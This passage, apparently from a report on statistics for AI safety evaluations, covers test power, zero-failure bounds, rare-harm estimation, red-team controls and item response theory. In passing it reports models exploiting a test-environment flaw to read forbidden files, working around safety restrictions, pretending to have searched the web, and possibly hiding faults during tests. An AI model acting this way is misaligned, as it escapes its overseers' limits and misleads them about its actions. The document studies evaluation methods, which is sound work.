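The last row also slightly understates the number of prompts needed. With 1,230 prompts, the company would expect only about six on which exactly one model failed, too few for the normal curve to be reliable. An exact one-sided test needs at least five such prompts, all favouring the same model, to detect a difference, and about 1,340 prompts in total for 80% power. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (Card, Henderson and colleagues, 2020) recommends planning by simulation, which works when failures are too few for the formula.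 The company would assume the two failure rates and the agreement between the models, generate many artificial results, run the intended test on each, and count how often it detects the difference.

Pairing at a correlation of 0.5 would raise SafetyBench's power to detect the halving from the 59% in Kaur's results to roughly 80%. AdvBench would still be too small, because the models' results would differ on only about four prompts on average.

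The correlation depends on how alike the models are. Across 40 comparisons of small open models, *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* found that pairing reduced the required number of questions by a median factor of 2.15. Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, found a factor of 4.2 when comparing models with compressed versions that store their numbers less precisely to save memory. A compressed model is nearly a copy of the original, so pairing will probably help less with two separately trained releases. A company can estimate the correlation from its last two releases.

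*When LLMs get significantly worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026) recommends removing items on which two versions of a model are unlikely to differ. Doing this cut MMLU-Pro by almost half while keeping most of the informative questions. A safety test could be cut further, since both models pass nearly all of it, but the score on the remaining prompts would no longer estimate the harm rate on the full set. And if the company kept mainly prompts that A had failed, it would bias the comparison in B's favour.

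Repeated responses can also replace some prompts. Miller gives a sample-size formula that allows for K responses per prompt from each model:

n = (1.96 + 0.842)² × (ω² + σ_A²/K_A + σ_B²/K_B) / δ²

Here δ is the difference to detect, ω² is the variance across prompts of the difference between the models' average scores, and σ_A² and σ_B² are each model's average variance among responses to the same prompt. In one of his examples, with 198 questions, collecting ten responses per question instead of one lowers the minimum detectable difference from 13.2 points to 7.5. If every prompt carried the same 1% risk for A and 0.5% for B, ten responses to each of 368 prompts would give the same precision as one response to each of 3,679 prompts. The extra responses would add no precision if each model always passed or always failed a given prompt.

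Miller also suggests that new evaluations contain at least 1,000 questions. That figure comes from an example with a three-point difference, which is far larger than the difference between two models that rarely fail.

### Power analysis in published evaluations

Low statistical power is an old problem in this field. Card and colleagues examined GLUE, a set of language tasks that researchers then used to rank models. On SST-2, one of those tasks, a comparison had 80% power only if the new model beat the best existing one by about 1.0 points, but papers claiming a record reported an average improvement of 0.6 points. From the typical overlap between models, Card and colleagues predicted that only 46% of the comparisons they collected had adequate power.

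More recent work has found similar results. In *Resolution Diagnostics*, all seven pairs of small models within two points of each other failed to meet the 80% standard, as did four of the ten pairs between two and five points apart. Every pair more than five points apart met it. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) examined benchmarks on which an AI judge gives scores from 0 to 5. The minimum detectable differences ranged from 0.41 to 1.24 points, but the median of 60 improvements taken from published papers was 0.28 points.

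Some evaluations report the smallest difference they could have detected. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026), a study of hidden biases in language models' decisions, gives minimum detectable differences for paired tests with 766 to 2,500 pairs of inputs. The smallest biases it found, between 1.5 and 2.2 points, came from experiments with more data or a less strict correction for multiple comparisons. The other experiments may therefore have missed biases this small.

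*Risk Governance for Generative AI Mental Health Support* (2026), which is closer to a safety comparison, tested whether an added safety layer made a chatbot more likely to direct people at risk to suitable help. The researchers set the smallest meaningful effect in advance and calculated that they needed 197 conversations per model. This is better than most practice, but such a calculation can easily mislead. They set the effect at 0.20 on Cohen's h, a scale on which the same percentage-point difference counts for more near 0% and 100%. Near the middle, 0.20 means a change from 50% to 60%, but for a harm rate of 1% it means a rise to about 4%. A safety tester who used the same threshold would therefore ignore any increase smaller than about fourfold.

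The study's number of conversations matches a formula that includes the variance of only one set of results. For a paired comparison, that formula is correct only if the correlation between the two sets is about 0.5. With no correlation, the study would need about twice as many conversations. *Resolution Diagnostics* describes a similar mistake, in which testers take a sample size based on one model's variance and then reduce it again for pairing. For scores of 65% and 60% with a correlation of 0.3, this gives 515 items instead of the correct 1,028.

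### Showing that the new model is no worse

Companies often cite "no significant regression" as evidence that safety has not declined, but the fewer prompts a test uses, the more likely it is to produce that result even when safety has declined. If B's harm rate were 2% and A's 1%, an unpaired one-sided test with 400 prompts would miss the doubling about two-thirds of the time. With 100 prompts, it would miss it about 85% of the time.

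A non-inferiority test removes this reward for weak testing. The company can conclude that B is no worse only if the whole interval for the increase in harm lies below the margin it set in advance. With too few prompts, the interval is too wide for the company to draw that conclusion.

For two models with the same true harm rate p and a margin Δ, the number of prompts per model is

n = (1.645 + 0.842)² × 2p(1 − p) / Δ²

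With a rate of 1% and a margin of half a percentage point, the company would need about 4,900 prompts per model. If both models answered the same prompts and their results had a correlation of 0.5, it would need half as many. The number depends heavily on the assumption that the models' true rates are equal. If B's true rate were 1.25%, still within the margin, the company would need about 22,000 prompts per model for an 80% chance of showing that B is within the margin. *Beyond Point Estimates* (2026) provides a non-inferiority test for two models that have answered the same clustered items.

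Drug regulators have long experience with these tests. The European Medicines Agency's draft *Guideline on non-inferiority and equivalence comparisons in clinical trials* (2025) covers "non-inferior safety", which means that a treatment does not raise the risk of an adverse reaction by an unacceptable amount. The agency wants researchers to base the margin on the acceptable increase in risk and fix it before the trial. It also warns against choosing an arbitrary margin just so that a feasible trial can meet it. With 400 prompts per model and harm rates of 1%, a company would need a margin of about 1.75 percentage points to have 80% power, which would let the harm rate nearly triple.

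The agency's other main concern is whether a trial could have detected a difference at all. A poor trial makes two treatments look alike, so superiority becomes harder to show and non-inferiority easier. Likewise, if a safety benchmark's prompts are too easy or its judge overlooks most harmful responses, both models will score close to 100% and B will pass. Drug researchers can guard against this by including a placebo group. Benchmark researchers could similarly run a model known to be less safe on the same prompts and confirm that its score is clearly lower.

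Equivalence is a stricter claim, that the models differ by less than the margin in either direction. OpenAI made this kind of claim when it wrote that GPT-5.4 Thinking "generally performs on par with" GPT-5.2 Thinking on a set of difficult safety prompts. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) recommends using a 95% interval to check that the difference lies within a preset margin. The standard procedure, two one-sided tests, uses a 90% interval because each test allows a 5% chance of error on its own side.

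A difference can be statistically significant and still fall within the margin for treating two scores as equivalent. *NOLLI* (2026), a set of puzzles in English and Korean, treats a model's performance in the two languages as equivalent if it differs by less than ten points. Four models showed significant differences of up to 4.8 points, which still counted as equivalent. A ten-point margin may be reasonable for puzzles, but it would be meaningless for a model with a harm rate of 1%, because a rise to 10% would count as equivalent.

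Singh examined 16 published claims that a compressed model was equivalent to its original and found no such margin declared in any of them. His tables of the number of items needed for an equivalence test give numbers too low for their stated 80% power, because his formula gives each of the two one-sided tests an 80% chance of success. When the models are truly equal, each test fails 20% of the time and the two never fail together, so both succeed only 60% of the time. Raising this to 80% takes about 39% more items. For harm rates of 1% and a margin of half a percentage point, an unpaired equivalence test needs about 6,800 prompts per model.

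Even a convincing equivalence result shows only that two models have similar average scores. In 145 of Singh's 1,707 comparisons, the compressed model had exactly the same score as its original, but in 128 of those 145, the two models got different items right.

### When a weak test does find a difference

A significant result from a weak test is likely to exaggerate the difference between the models. Suppose the true harm rate falls from 1% to 0.5% and each model answers 400 independent prompts. The standard error of the difference is 0.61 percentage points, so a two-sided test at the 5% level requires an observed difference of about 1.2 points. Any improvement the company finds significant will therefore be more than twice the true one.

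Gelman and Carlin (2014), in *Beyond Power Calculations*, call the average size of this overestimate the exaggeration ratio. The ratio is only 1.12 at 80% power, but it becomes a problem when power is below about 50%. The test in this example has about 13% power, for which *The statistical properties of RCTs and a proposal for shrinkage* (2020) gives a ratio of about 2.9. A half-point improvement that reached significance would therefore appear, on average, to be nearly one and a half points. If a company published only its significant improvements, the published gains would add up to far more progress than its models had made.

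A significant result can also make the safer model look more harmful. In the example, this happens in about one significant result in 50. But if B's true rate were 0.9%, making it only slightly safer than A, about a third of significant results from 400 prompts would show B as more harmful. Gelman and Carlin find that such errors become a serious problem when power falls below about 10%.

The original article recommended these calculations both before and after collecting data, but Gelman later described them as having mainly rhetorical value and, as Lakens (2025) points out, said he would not use the method in practice. The calculation requires the true difference, which nobody knows, and the observed difference is a poor substitute. If the tester treats the observed difference as the true one, a result that only just reaches significance always gives a power of about 50%, so the calculation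 adds nothing to the p-value. For AI models, the differences that earlier releases showed on large tests are a better guide. If those were usually around half a point, a tester who sees a three-point improvement on 400 prompts has reason to run more prompts before announcing it.

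## What a test with no failures shows about rare harms

Most of the calculations so far need at least a few failures, and a safe model may not produce any. Suppose model B responds safely to all 520 prompts of AdvBench, one of the suites in Kaur's simulation. Its observed harm rate is zero, but its true rate could still be one in 200.

### The highest harm rate that fits a clean result

If the true harm rate is p and the prompts are independent, the probability of no failures in n prompts is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which this probability falls to 5%:

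(1 − p)^520 = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/520) = 0.57%

This is about one in 174. For small p, the solution is close to 3/n because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. This shortcut, called the rule of three, gives 0.58% here. The bound is one-sided; a two-sided 95% Clopper-Pearson interval would have an upper limit of 0.71%.

A bound on one model's harm rate doesn't show which of two models has the lower rate. If model A also passed all 520 prompts, both models would have the same bound, and their true rates could still differ by half a percentage point in either direction. If A failed once, the models' results would differ on only one prompt, and McNemar's exact test would give a p-value of 1.

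The calculation assumes that the judge catches every harmful response. If it misses one in five, the bound on the actual rate of harmful responses rises to 0.72%. Related prompts also weaken the result. With the design effect of 1.9 used earlier, 520 prompts provide about as much information as 274 independent ones, which gives a bound of roughly 1.1%. That figure is only a guide, since Kaur recommends modelling the dependence directly instead of putting a reduced sample size into the exact formula.

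The bound also applies only to requests like those in the test. Harm could be concentrated in requests that the benchmark almost never includes, so a test with no failures gives no upper limit on the harm rate in real use unless we assume something about how the test requests relate to real ones. Kaur compared the prompts in AdvBench and HarmBench with 9,089 real user queries and found that the benchmark prompts were more than three times as similar to one another as to the queries. But the queries came from ordinary use, so the benchmarks may still resemble what attackers ask.

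When a test repeats each scenario, the upper bound on the failure rate depends on whether we count attempts or scenarios. Anthropic tested Claude Fable 5.1 as a browser agent in 110 scenarios containing malicious instructions, with ten attack attempts at each. No attempt succeeded with the model's strongest safeguards on. If we treat the 1,100 attempts as independent, the upper bound on the attack success rate is 0.27% per attempt. Counting scenarios is more cautious, and gives an upper bound of 2.7% on the share of similar scenarios in which an attack could succeed at least once in ten tries.

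### Harm rates that a benchmark can and cannot certify

Kaur uses the term false certification for a clean result from a model whose harm rate is too high. Its probability is again (1 − p)ⁿ, this time with p chosen in advance:

| True harm rate | 520 prompts | 2,100 prompts | 10,000 prompts | 100,000 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5% | <0.1% | <0.1% | <0.1% |
| 0.1% | 59.4% | 12.2% | <0.1% | <0.1% |
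| 0.01% | 94.9% | 81.1% | 36.8% | <0.1% |
| 0.001% | 99.5% | 97.9% | 90.5% | 36.8% |

A model that fails on 1% of prompts like those in AdvBench would almost always fail at least once on the benchmark. A model that fails on 0.1% would more often than not show no failures, and one that fails on 0.01% would show none about 19 times in 20.

How far a clean result should change anyone's mind also depends on how often a safe model would produce one. Let p_u be the harm rate of an unsafe model and p_s that of a safe one. The two models produce clean results with probabilities (1 − p_u)ⁿ and (1 − p_s)ⁿ, and the likelihood ratio is

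[(1 − p_u) / (1 − p_s)]ⁿ

The odds that the model is unsafe after the test are the odds before it multiplied by this ratio. With 520 prompts and failure rates of 1% for an unsafe model and 0.5% for a safe one, the ratio is 0.073, so a 50% chance that the model is unsafe falls to about 7%. With rates of 0.1% and 0.05%, the ratio is 0.77, and the same 50% chance falls only to 44%.

Kaur calls the largest change in the odds that one result can produce, within a fixed testing budget, the evidential ceiling. A benchmark reaches its ceiling as evidence of safety when the model never fails, so the formula also gives the lowest harm rate for which a clean result can meet a chosen standard:

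p_min ≈ −ln τ / [N(1 − r)]

Here N is the largest number of independent prompts a company could afford to run, r is p_s/p_u, and τ is the likelihood ratio the company requires. With 100,000 prompts and r = 0.5, a test with no failures can halve the odds for harm rates down to about one in 72,000, but it can cut the odds a hundredfold only for rates down to about one in 11,000. For rarer harms, no benchmark of N or fewer prompts can reach τ.

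Kaur arranges the possible claims in a ladder. Any clean result supports an upper bound, and stronger claims need the following numbers of prompts without a failure, again with r = 0.5:

| Claim | Unsafe rate 1% | 0.1% | 0.01% | 0.001% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Odds of being unsafe halved | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 | 138,629 |
| False certification below 5% | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 | 299,572 |
| Odds cut tenfold | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 | 460,514 |
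| Odds cut a hundredfold | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 | 921,028 |

With no failures on AdvBench, a company worried about a 1% harm rate could claim a tenfold reduction in the odds, but one worried about a 0.01% rate could claim only the upper bound of one in 174. At the loss ratio of 100 used earlier, a company that starts from even odds needs the numbers in the last row.

These numbers depend on treating a model with half the harm rate as safe, but that choice has a limited effect. Even if the safe model never failed, the likelihood ratio would be (1 − p_u)ⁿ, and the required number of prompts would fall only by about half. Changing the scoring rule can matter more. A judge that also counts borderline responses raises the measured harm rate and may make a category testable with a feasible number of prompts, though the claim then covers borderline responses as well as serious ones. The true harm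 rates are largely unmeasured, so Kaur doesn't say that harms in any particular category, such as help with biological weapons, are too rare for benchmarks to test.

### When one failure tells more than a clean result

If the model fails exactly once, the likelihood ratio is

(p_u / p_s) × [(1 − p_u) / (1 − p_s)]ⁿ⁻¹

If an unsafe model fails on 0.1% of prompts and a safe one on 0.05%, the unsafe model is 1.54 times as likely to fail exactly once in 520 prompts. One failure therefore raises the odds that the model is unsafe by 54%, while no failures would lower them by 23%. With rates of 1% and 0.5%, the ratio is 0.15, so one failure is evidence of safety, and no failures would be stronger evidence. At these rates an unsafe model would fail about five times on average and a safe one between two and three times, so a single failure fits the safe model better.

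Kaur finds that a clean result and a single failure carry equal weight when the unsafe rate is about ln(1/r) / [2n(1 − r)], which is 0.13% for 520 prompts and r = 0.5. Below that rate, one failure shifts the odds more than a clean result does. As harm becomes rarer, a clean result shifts the odds less and less, while the effect of one failure approaches a doubling of the odds.

One failure can also show that the model is capable of the harmful behaviour. If testers reproduce the failure using a procedure with a 1% false-positive rate, the odds that the model has the capability rise about a hundredfold. A clean result barely changes those odds, because a capable model that rarely misbehaves would usually pass the test too.

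One instance of misbehavior doesn't show that a model misbehaves more often than its predecessor. In one of thousands of trials by an external tester, Claude Fable 5.1 used a flaw in the test environment to read files it should not have been able to reach. Anthropic reports that the tester then searched earlier results and found that Claude Fable 5 had done the same thing. Without that search, the incident could easily have looked like a decline in safety. Claude Opus 5 took the test only after the tester had fixed the flaw, so its results don't show how it would have behaved with the flaw present.

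### Reference models with a known fault

Red-teamers, the people or programs that try to make a model misbehave, often report their attack success rate, the share of attempts that produce harm. This rate alone doesn't show how much a failed attack should reassure anyone. Let q_u be the probability that a procedure elicits harm from an unsafe model, and q_s the probability that it does so from an acceptably safe one. If n independent runs of the procedure all fail to elicit harm, the likelihood ratio is

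[(1 − q_u) / (1 − q_s)]ⁿ

In Kaur's illustration, an attack procedure succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones, so one unsuccessful run cuts the odds that a model is unsafe by a factor of nine. If unsafe models had a harm rate of 0.1% and safe ones 0.05%, a fixed benchmark would need about 4,400 prompts without a failure to cut the odds as much. If the procedure still succeeded against 90% of unsafe models but also against 85% of safe ones, five unsuccessful runs would cut the odds by a factor of less than eight. If it succeeded against 90% of both, no number of unsuccessful runs would change the odds.

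A run here means the whole procedure from the start. A red-teamer who tries a hundred prompts, adapting each to the previous response, has completed one run. Counting the prompts as a hundred runs would greatly overstate the evidence.

To estimate q_u, testers need a positive control, a reference model they know has the fault. Kaur says that laboratories routinely build such models but almost never report how often their procedures detect the fault. Testers also need to estimate q_s, which is harder because it requires a model that everyone agrees is acceptable.

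If a procedure exposes the fault in nine of ten reference runs, the 95% interval for q_u still extends down to about 56% because there are so few runs. With q_s at 10%, one run that doesn't expose the fault in the new model might then only halve the odds that the model has it, instead of dividing them by nine. If evaluation awareness leads the new model to hide its fault during tests and the reference model doesn't hide its own, the reference runs will also overstate how well the procedure detects the fault in the new model.

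### Clean results on tasks with several steps

Some tests measure whether an agent could complete a dangerous task, so a clean result means the agent never succeeded. Because complete successes are rare, testers may run the agent a few times from the start of each step. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) shows that the meaning of such a result depends on how much progress the agent loses when it makes a mistake.

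Suppose a task has four steps and the agent fails all ten attempts at each. At 97.5% confidence, this record is compatible with a success rate of up to about 8.8% at every step. At that rate, the probability of four successes in a row is 0.006%. If every mistake sends the agent back to the start, a successful run could begin at 166 points in 169 attempts at single steps, so the probability of completing the task is at most about 1%. If the agent keeps its progress after a mistake, the same record supports that limit for only ten such attempts.

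Both figures assume that no step is easier in real use than from the testers' prepared starting point. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues note that the test doesn't check this assumption. Two models with no failures on the same test could also pose different risks if only one works in a product that saves its progress.

### Estimating harms too rare to count

Anthropic's automated behavioural audit for Claude Mythos 5.1, the same model as Fable 5.1 with fewer safeguards, ran about 4,100 sessions based on about 2,100 scenario descriptions. If a behaviour never appeared and the sessions were independent, the rule of three would give an upper bound of about 0.07% on its rate. In the system card, Anthropic says that for some rare behaviours "no feasible number of investigations could characterize them well", and calls this an inherent limitation of behavioural evaluations. The limitation applies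 to evaluations that only count failures. Other methods can estimate the rates of rarer events from the same number of runs, but each relies on an assumption in place of some of the missing data.

**Importance sampling** draws responses from a source that produces harm more often, then gives each harmful response less weight to correct for this:

estimated harm rate = average of [harmful (1 or 0) × probability under the original model / probability under the altered source]

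In importance sampling, if an altered model is 1,000 times as likely as the original to write a particular harmful response, that response counts as a thousandth of a failure. Wu and Hilton tested a version that alters the prompts instead of the model in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024). They used very small language models and outputs with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. They had measured these probabilities with more than four billion random prompts. With about 65,000 runs, importance sampling gave better estimates than extrapolating from the models' internal values, and both did better than plain sampling. The outputs were single tokens (words or parts of words), which are far simpler than a harmful plan or conversation.

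*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) applied the method to whole responses from five small open-weight models. It estimated harm probabilities of around one in 10,000 from 500 responses per prompt. With plain sampling, 500 responses would include no harmful ones 95% of the time. Overall, the method needed 10 to 20 times fewer responses than plain sampling.

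Their brute-force checks also show that testing each prompt once can miss harmful responses. Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B each gave a harmful response to 1.6% of 313 harmful prompts when they answered once. After 10,000 responses per prompt, Llama had given at least one harmful response to 74.0% of the prompts and Qwen to 63.9%, so the two models differed under repeated sampling despite having the same single-response score.

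Results like these need an extremely accurate judge. If a judge wrongly flagged one safe response in 10,000, its errors alone would mark 63% of prompts as harmful after 10,000 responses to each. The judge in this study was probably better than that, because it flagged only 17.9% of prompts for Olmo 3 7B. Results also depend on how prompts are worded. When Angell and colleagues had another model reword prompts without trying to make them more effective, the harm probability for some changed by several orders of magnitude.

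The method requires access to the model's weights, so outsiders can't use it on most frontier models. It can also miss a kind of harm that the altered model rarely produces, and the estimate may look precise while being far too low. A more modest aim is a guaranteed lower bound. According to *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026), plain sampling usually gives a lower bound of zero for a well-trained model, and steering generation towards harmful responses can give a higher one that is still rigorous. Such a bound can show that a model exceeds a limit, but not that it is safe.

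**Severity scales** break a rare event into a series of more common ones. Suppose one response in ten reaches the first level of severity, one in ten of those reaches the second, and one in ten of those reaches the third. The probability of reaching the third level is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or one in 1,000, and testers can estimate each factor from a modest number of responses. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that keeps the prompts that reach one level and varies them to look for prompts that reach the next. The researchers needed as few as 200 evaluations, and because the method uses only the model's responses, they could apply it to GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

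Eshra and colleagues measured excessively long output on these two models, and both long and repetitive output on ten open-weight ones. Both behaviours have a natural scale, but dangerous answers may not, because a model might go straight from refusing to complying with no intermediate levels. The prompts came from a mathematical procedure that picks words from another model's vocabulary, and the researchers say that the probabilities are not estimates of how common the behaviour is in real use. The probabilities are better suited to comparing models on the same artificial prompts.

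**Tail extrapolation** uses the riskiest prompts in a test to predict how risky the riskiest prompts in a much larger set will be. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) start with each prompt's elicitation probability p, the chance that one response to it shows the harmful behaviour. They convert p to a score, −ln(−ln p), and fit a straight line between the ten highest scores and the logarithm of the share of test prompts that score at least as high. They then extend the line to estimate the risk from rarer prompts.

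For example, suppose one prompt in 100 has at least a 1 in 10⁸ (100 million) chance of producing a harmful response, and one in 1,000 has at least a 1 in 10⁴ (10,000) chance. The exponent halves, from 8 to 4, as the prompts become ten times rarer. If the exponent keeps halving, one prompt in 10,000 will have at least a 1% chance, and one in 100,000 at least a 10% chance. A test of 1,000 prompts could easily produce no harmful responses and still support this forecast.

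Jones and colleagues used tests of 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast results for sets of up to 90,000. For requests about dangerous substances, they forecast the highest probability that any single prompt would elicit the harmful output, and were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. Some of the remaining errors must have been very large, because the average error was a factor of about 50 (1.7 orders of magnitude). To save computation, in most of these experiments they measured the probability of one specific harmful text, which leaves out other ways of giving the same information.

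The forecast assumes that the line stays straight and that the test contains the kinds of prompt that will prove riskiest. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) tested the forecast on real prompts marked as toxic, measuring risk as the probability that a response begins with an offensive word. The forecast underestimated the highest risk for all eleven models. The paper shows that part of the error is noise that affects every model in the same way, but the rest depends on the shape of each model's tail. Comparing two models' forecasts could therefore give the wrong answer even if both used the same prompts, because the errors may not cancel.

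Schwarzer and Niekum propose training models so that their worst failures become easier to forecast. In a game where a model had to keep a password secret, this training reduced the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60. The idea is promising, but no one has yet shown that it works on a frontier model.

### Whether monitoring real use fills the gap

Real use supplies far more data than any benchmark. A million independent conversations without a failure would give an upper bound of three in a million on the failure rate, and the requests would be ones that people actually make. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman, Gillman and colleagues, 2026) points out that events never seen during development can become common at that scale.

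Developers can get some of this benefit before release. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took conversations with earlier OpenAI models, had a new model write the next response, and used an AI judge to measure 20 kinds of misbehaviour. They analysed about 1.3 million conversations across four releases. When the rate of a misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between models, the simulation predicted the direction of the change correctly 84% of the time. Most predicted rates were within a factor of two to five of the real ones.

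The largest forecasting error for GPT-5.4 involved the model using its browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched the web. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations, but the real rate was 35.2. Overall, the forecasts for GPT-5.4 were no better than assuming that every rate would stay the same as for the previous model. They did better in the categories where the rate changed, which are the ones that matter for deciding whether a new model is safer.

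For new kinds of misbehaviour, the study set its detection threshold at about 0.003%, or three in 100,000. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that a simulation of one million conversations is unlikely to include a failure that happens once in 10 million. The chance of seeing at least one is about 10%. New abilities could also lead people to use a model in ways that don't appear in the old conversations.

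Monitoring after release doesn't require simulating use, but it still depends on the judge. If one conversation in 100,000 is harmful and the judge wrongly flags one harmless conversation in 1,000, there will be about 100 false alarms for each harmful conversation. People can review the flagged conversations, but they won't see the harmful ones the judge missed. To estimate how many the judge misses, a company can add conversations it knows are harmful, again as a positive control.

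Published monitoring results are often too coarse to compare models. Anthropic reports that Fable 5.1 worked around safety restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions inside the company. It gave the same upper limit for similar behaviour by Opus 5, and described the rate as comparable to Mythos 5's. Two models' rates could both be below 0.01% and still differ tenfold. If Anthropic published the exact counts and the number of completions monitored, readers could calculate a confidence interval for the difference.

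Large-scale monitoring therefore lets a company measure rarer harms, perhaps down to rates of one in a million if the judge is good enough. It helps little with a harm that must never happen, because it can count the harm only after it has occurred. For harms too rare for a feasible test, Kaur asks companies to state that a test with no failures can't certify safety and to name the other evidence they rely on.

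## Finding which test items separate the models

In the example with 400 prompts, only the six on which models A and B had different results helped show which model is safer. A benchmark made up mostly of prompts like those six would need far fewer prompts. Educational testers have long looked for such items by studying which test-takers passed which items, and AI researchers now apply the same methods to safety benchmarks. The methods are good at finding faulty items and at ranking very different models with few items, but they help less in comparing two successive releases from one company.

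### Item statistics from a small table

Suppose six models take a test of six items, where 1 is a safe response and 0 a harmful one:

| Item | Models 1 to 6 | Share passing | Upper-lower index | Item-rest correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 1 1 1 1 1 | 1.00 | 0.00 | undefined |
| 2 | 1 1 1 1 1 0 | 0.83 | 0.33 | 0.45 |
| 3 | 1 1 1 1 0 0 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.53 |
| 4 | 1 1 1 0 0 0 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.89 |
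| 5 | 1 1 0 0 0 0 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.37 |
| 6 | 0 0 1 0 1 1 | 0.50 | −0.33 | −0.67 |
| Total | 5 5 5 3 3 2 | | | |

The share of models that pass an item is its difficulty index. Confusingly, a higher number means an easier item.

Discrimination is how sharply an item separates models that have more of the measured trait from models that have less. The upper-lower index measures it as the share of the top half that passed the item minus the share of the bottom half that passed. All three top models passed item 4 and none of the bottom three did, so its index is 1.00.

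The item-rest correlation uses every model's score instead of comparing two groups of models. It is the ordinary correlation between the models' results on one item and their total scores on all the others. The total leaves out the item because it would otherwise correlate partly with itself. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) calculated it for 567 questions from the MMLU exam, using the answers of 66 models. One question had a correlation of 0.84. Other questions had correlations that were near zero or negative, because some models that did well on the rest of the exam got them wrong.

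A reliability coefficient describes the test as a whole. It estimates how much of the variance in total scores comes from real differences between the models. For pass/fail items the usual one is KR-20:

KR-20 = k/(k − 1) × [1 − Σp(1 − p) / variance of the total scores]

Here k is the number of items and p is the share of models passing each one. If the items were unrelated, the variance of the totals would equal the sum of the item variances, and KR-20 would be zero. If the models that pass one item tend to pass the others, the totals vary more and KR-20 moves towards one. In the table, the item variances add up to 1.08 and the totals have a variance of 1.47, so KR-20 is 0.32, which is poor. Cronbach's alpha extends the formula to items with graded scores.

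Removing item 6 raises KR-20 to 0.78. Model 3 also no longer ties with models 1 and 2 for the top score, because it had matched them only by passing item 6, the one item on which the better models did worse.

Item 1 can't help compare the models because they all passed it. *Psychometrics in Behavioral Software Engineering* (2020) explains that test builders prefer items with large variance. For a pass/fail item, the variance is p(1 − p), where p is the fraction of the group that passes. It is greatest when half the group passes and zero when all pass or all fail.

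Test items that don't separate the models can be common. Pall (2026), in *Scoring-Rule Sensitivity in LLM Evaluation*, tested 12 models on 406 questions about Indian financial regulation, and all 12 had the same result on 148 of them. Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, collected the answers of 114 models to 20,986 benchmark items. They discarded about a third of the items in one easy safety subset, nearly all because every general-purpose model gave the same answer. They discarded only two of the 1,285 items in the hardest set of mathematics questions.

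But cutting such items distorts the harm rate. If models A and B shared three failures, there were nine prompts on which at least one of them failed. A company that kept only those nine would measure harm rates of 89% and 44% instead of 2% and 1%.

### Why reliability depends on the group tested

Reliability belongs to a test and a group of test-takers together:

reliability = variance of true scores / (variance of true scores + variance of error)

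Suppose a benchmark's error has a standard deviation of two percentage points. Its reliability is 225/229, or 0.98, among a wide range of models whose true scores have a standard deviation of 15 points. Its reliability falls to 1/5, or 0.20, among frontier models whose true scores have a standard deviation of one point, even though the items and scoring are the same. Testers call this effect range restriction.

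If true scores and errors are normally distributed, this benchmark will rank two randomly chosen models correctly 96% of the time in the wide group but only 65% of the time in the frontier group, not much better than the 50% expected from guessing. A frontier model that scores two points above its group's average probably has a true score only about 0.4 points above that average.

On a real safety test, the standard error also shrinks as scores approach 100%, but the differences between models can shrink just as fast. With 400 prompts and harm rates around 1.5%, the standard error is about 0.6 percentage points. If the models' true harm rates have a standard deviation of 0.3 points, the reliability is again about 0.20. A high reliability figure in a benchmark's documentation is therefore little help in a release decision unless it comes from models about as similar as the two being compared.

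There is also a formula for the reliability of a difference between two scores. If the two sets of scores have equal variances, it is

reliability of the difference = [(r₁ + r₂)/2 − r₁₂] / (1 − r₁₂)

Here r₁ and r₂ are the reliabilities of the two scores, and r₁₂ is the correlation between them across test-takers. If both scores have a reliability of 0.9 and their correlation is 0.8, the reliability of their difference is only 0.5. Psychologists use the formula to warn about measuring change, and it may seem to apply to a new model and its predecessor.

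The formula for the reliability of a difference describes how well a test ranks many test-takers by how much each of them changed, so applying it to a single pair of models would usually be a mistake. Suppose 20 companies each release a new model, and every new model is exactly five points safer than the old one. The reliability of the difference is zero because all the models improved equally, yet a large enough test would clearly show all 20 improvements. The paired standard error is the right tool for comparing two models.

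### Difficulty and ability on one scale

The classical statistics for an item depend on which models took the test, so an item that 90% of one group passes might look hard in a weaker group. Item response theory tries to separate item difficulty from model ability by placing both on the same scale. In a safety test, "ability" means the tendency to give responses that the benchmark counts as safe.

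The most common version for safety benchmarks is the two-parameter logistic model:

P(pass) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ (theta) is the model's ability, b is the item's difficulty and a is its discrimination. A model whose ability equals the item's difficulty passes half the time. A larger a makes the chance of passing rise more steeply around that point.

The one-parameter model, also called the Rasch model, gives every item the same discrimination. A three-parameter model adds a floor for lucky guesses, and a four-parameter model also adds a ceiling below 100% for items that even the best test-takers sometimes miss.

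Under the two-parameter model, the amount that one response reveals about ability is the item's information:

information = a² × P × (1 − P)

The standard error of a model's ability estimate is roughly one divided by the square root of the items' total information. An item with a discrimination of 2 contributes 4 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 1.0, when its difficulty equals the model's ability. If the model's ability is two units above the difficulty, the model passes 98% of the time and the item contributes about 0.07. About 14 such easy items provide as much information as one item matched to the model's ability. Reducing the standard error to a quarter of a unit would take 16 matched items or about 226 easy ones.

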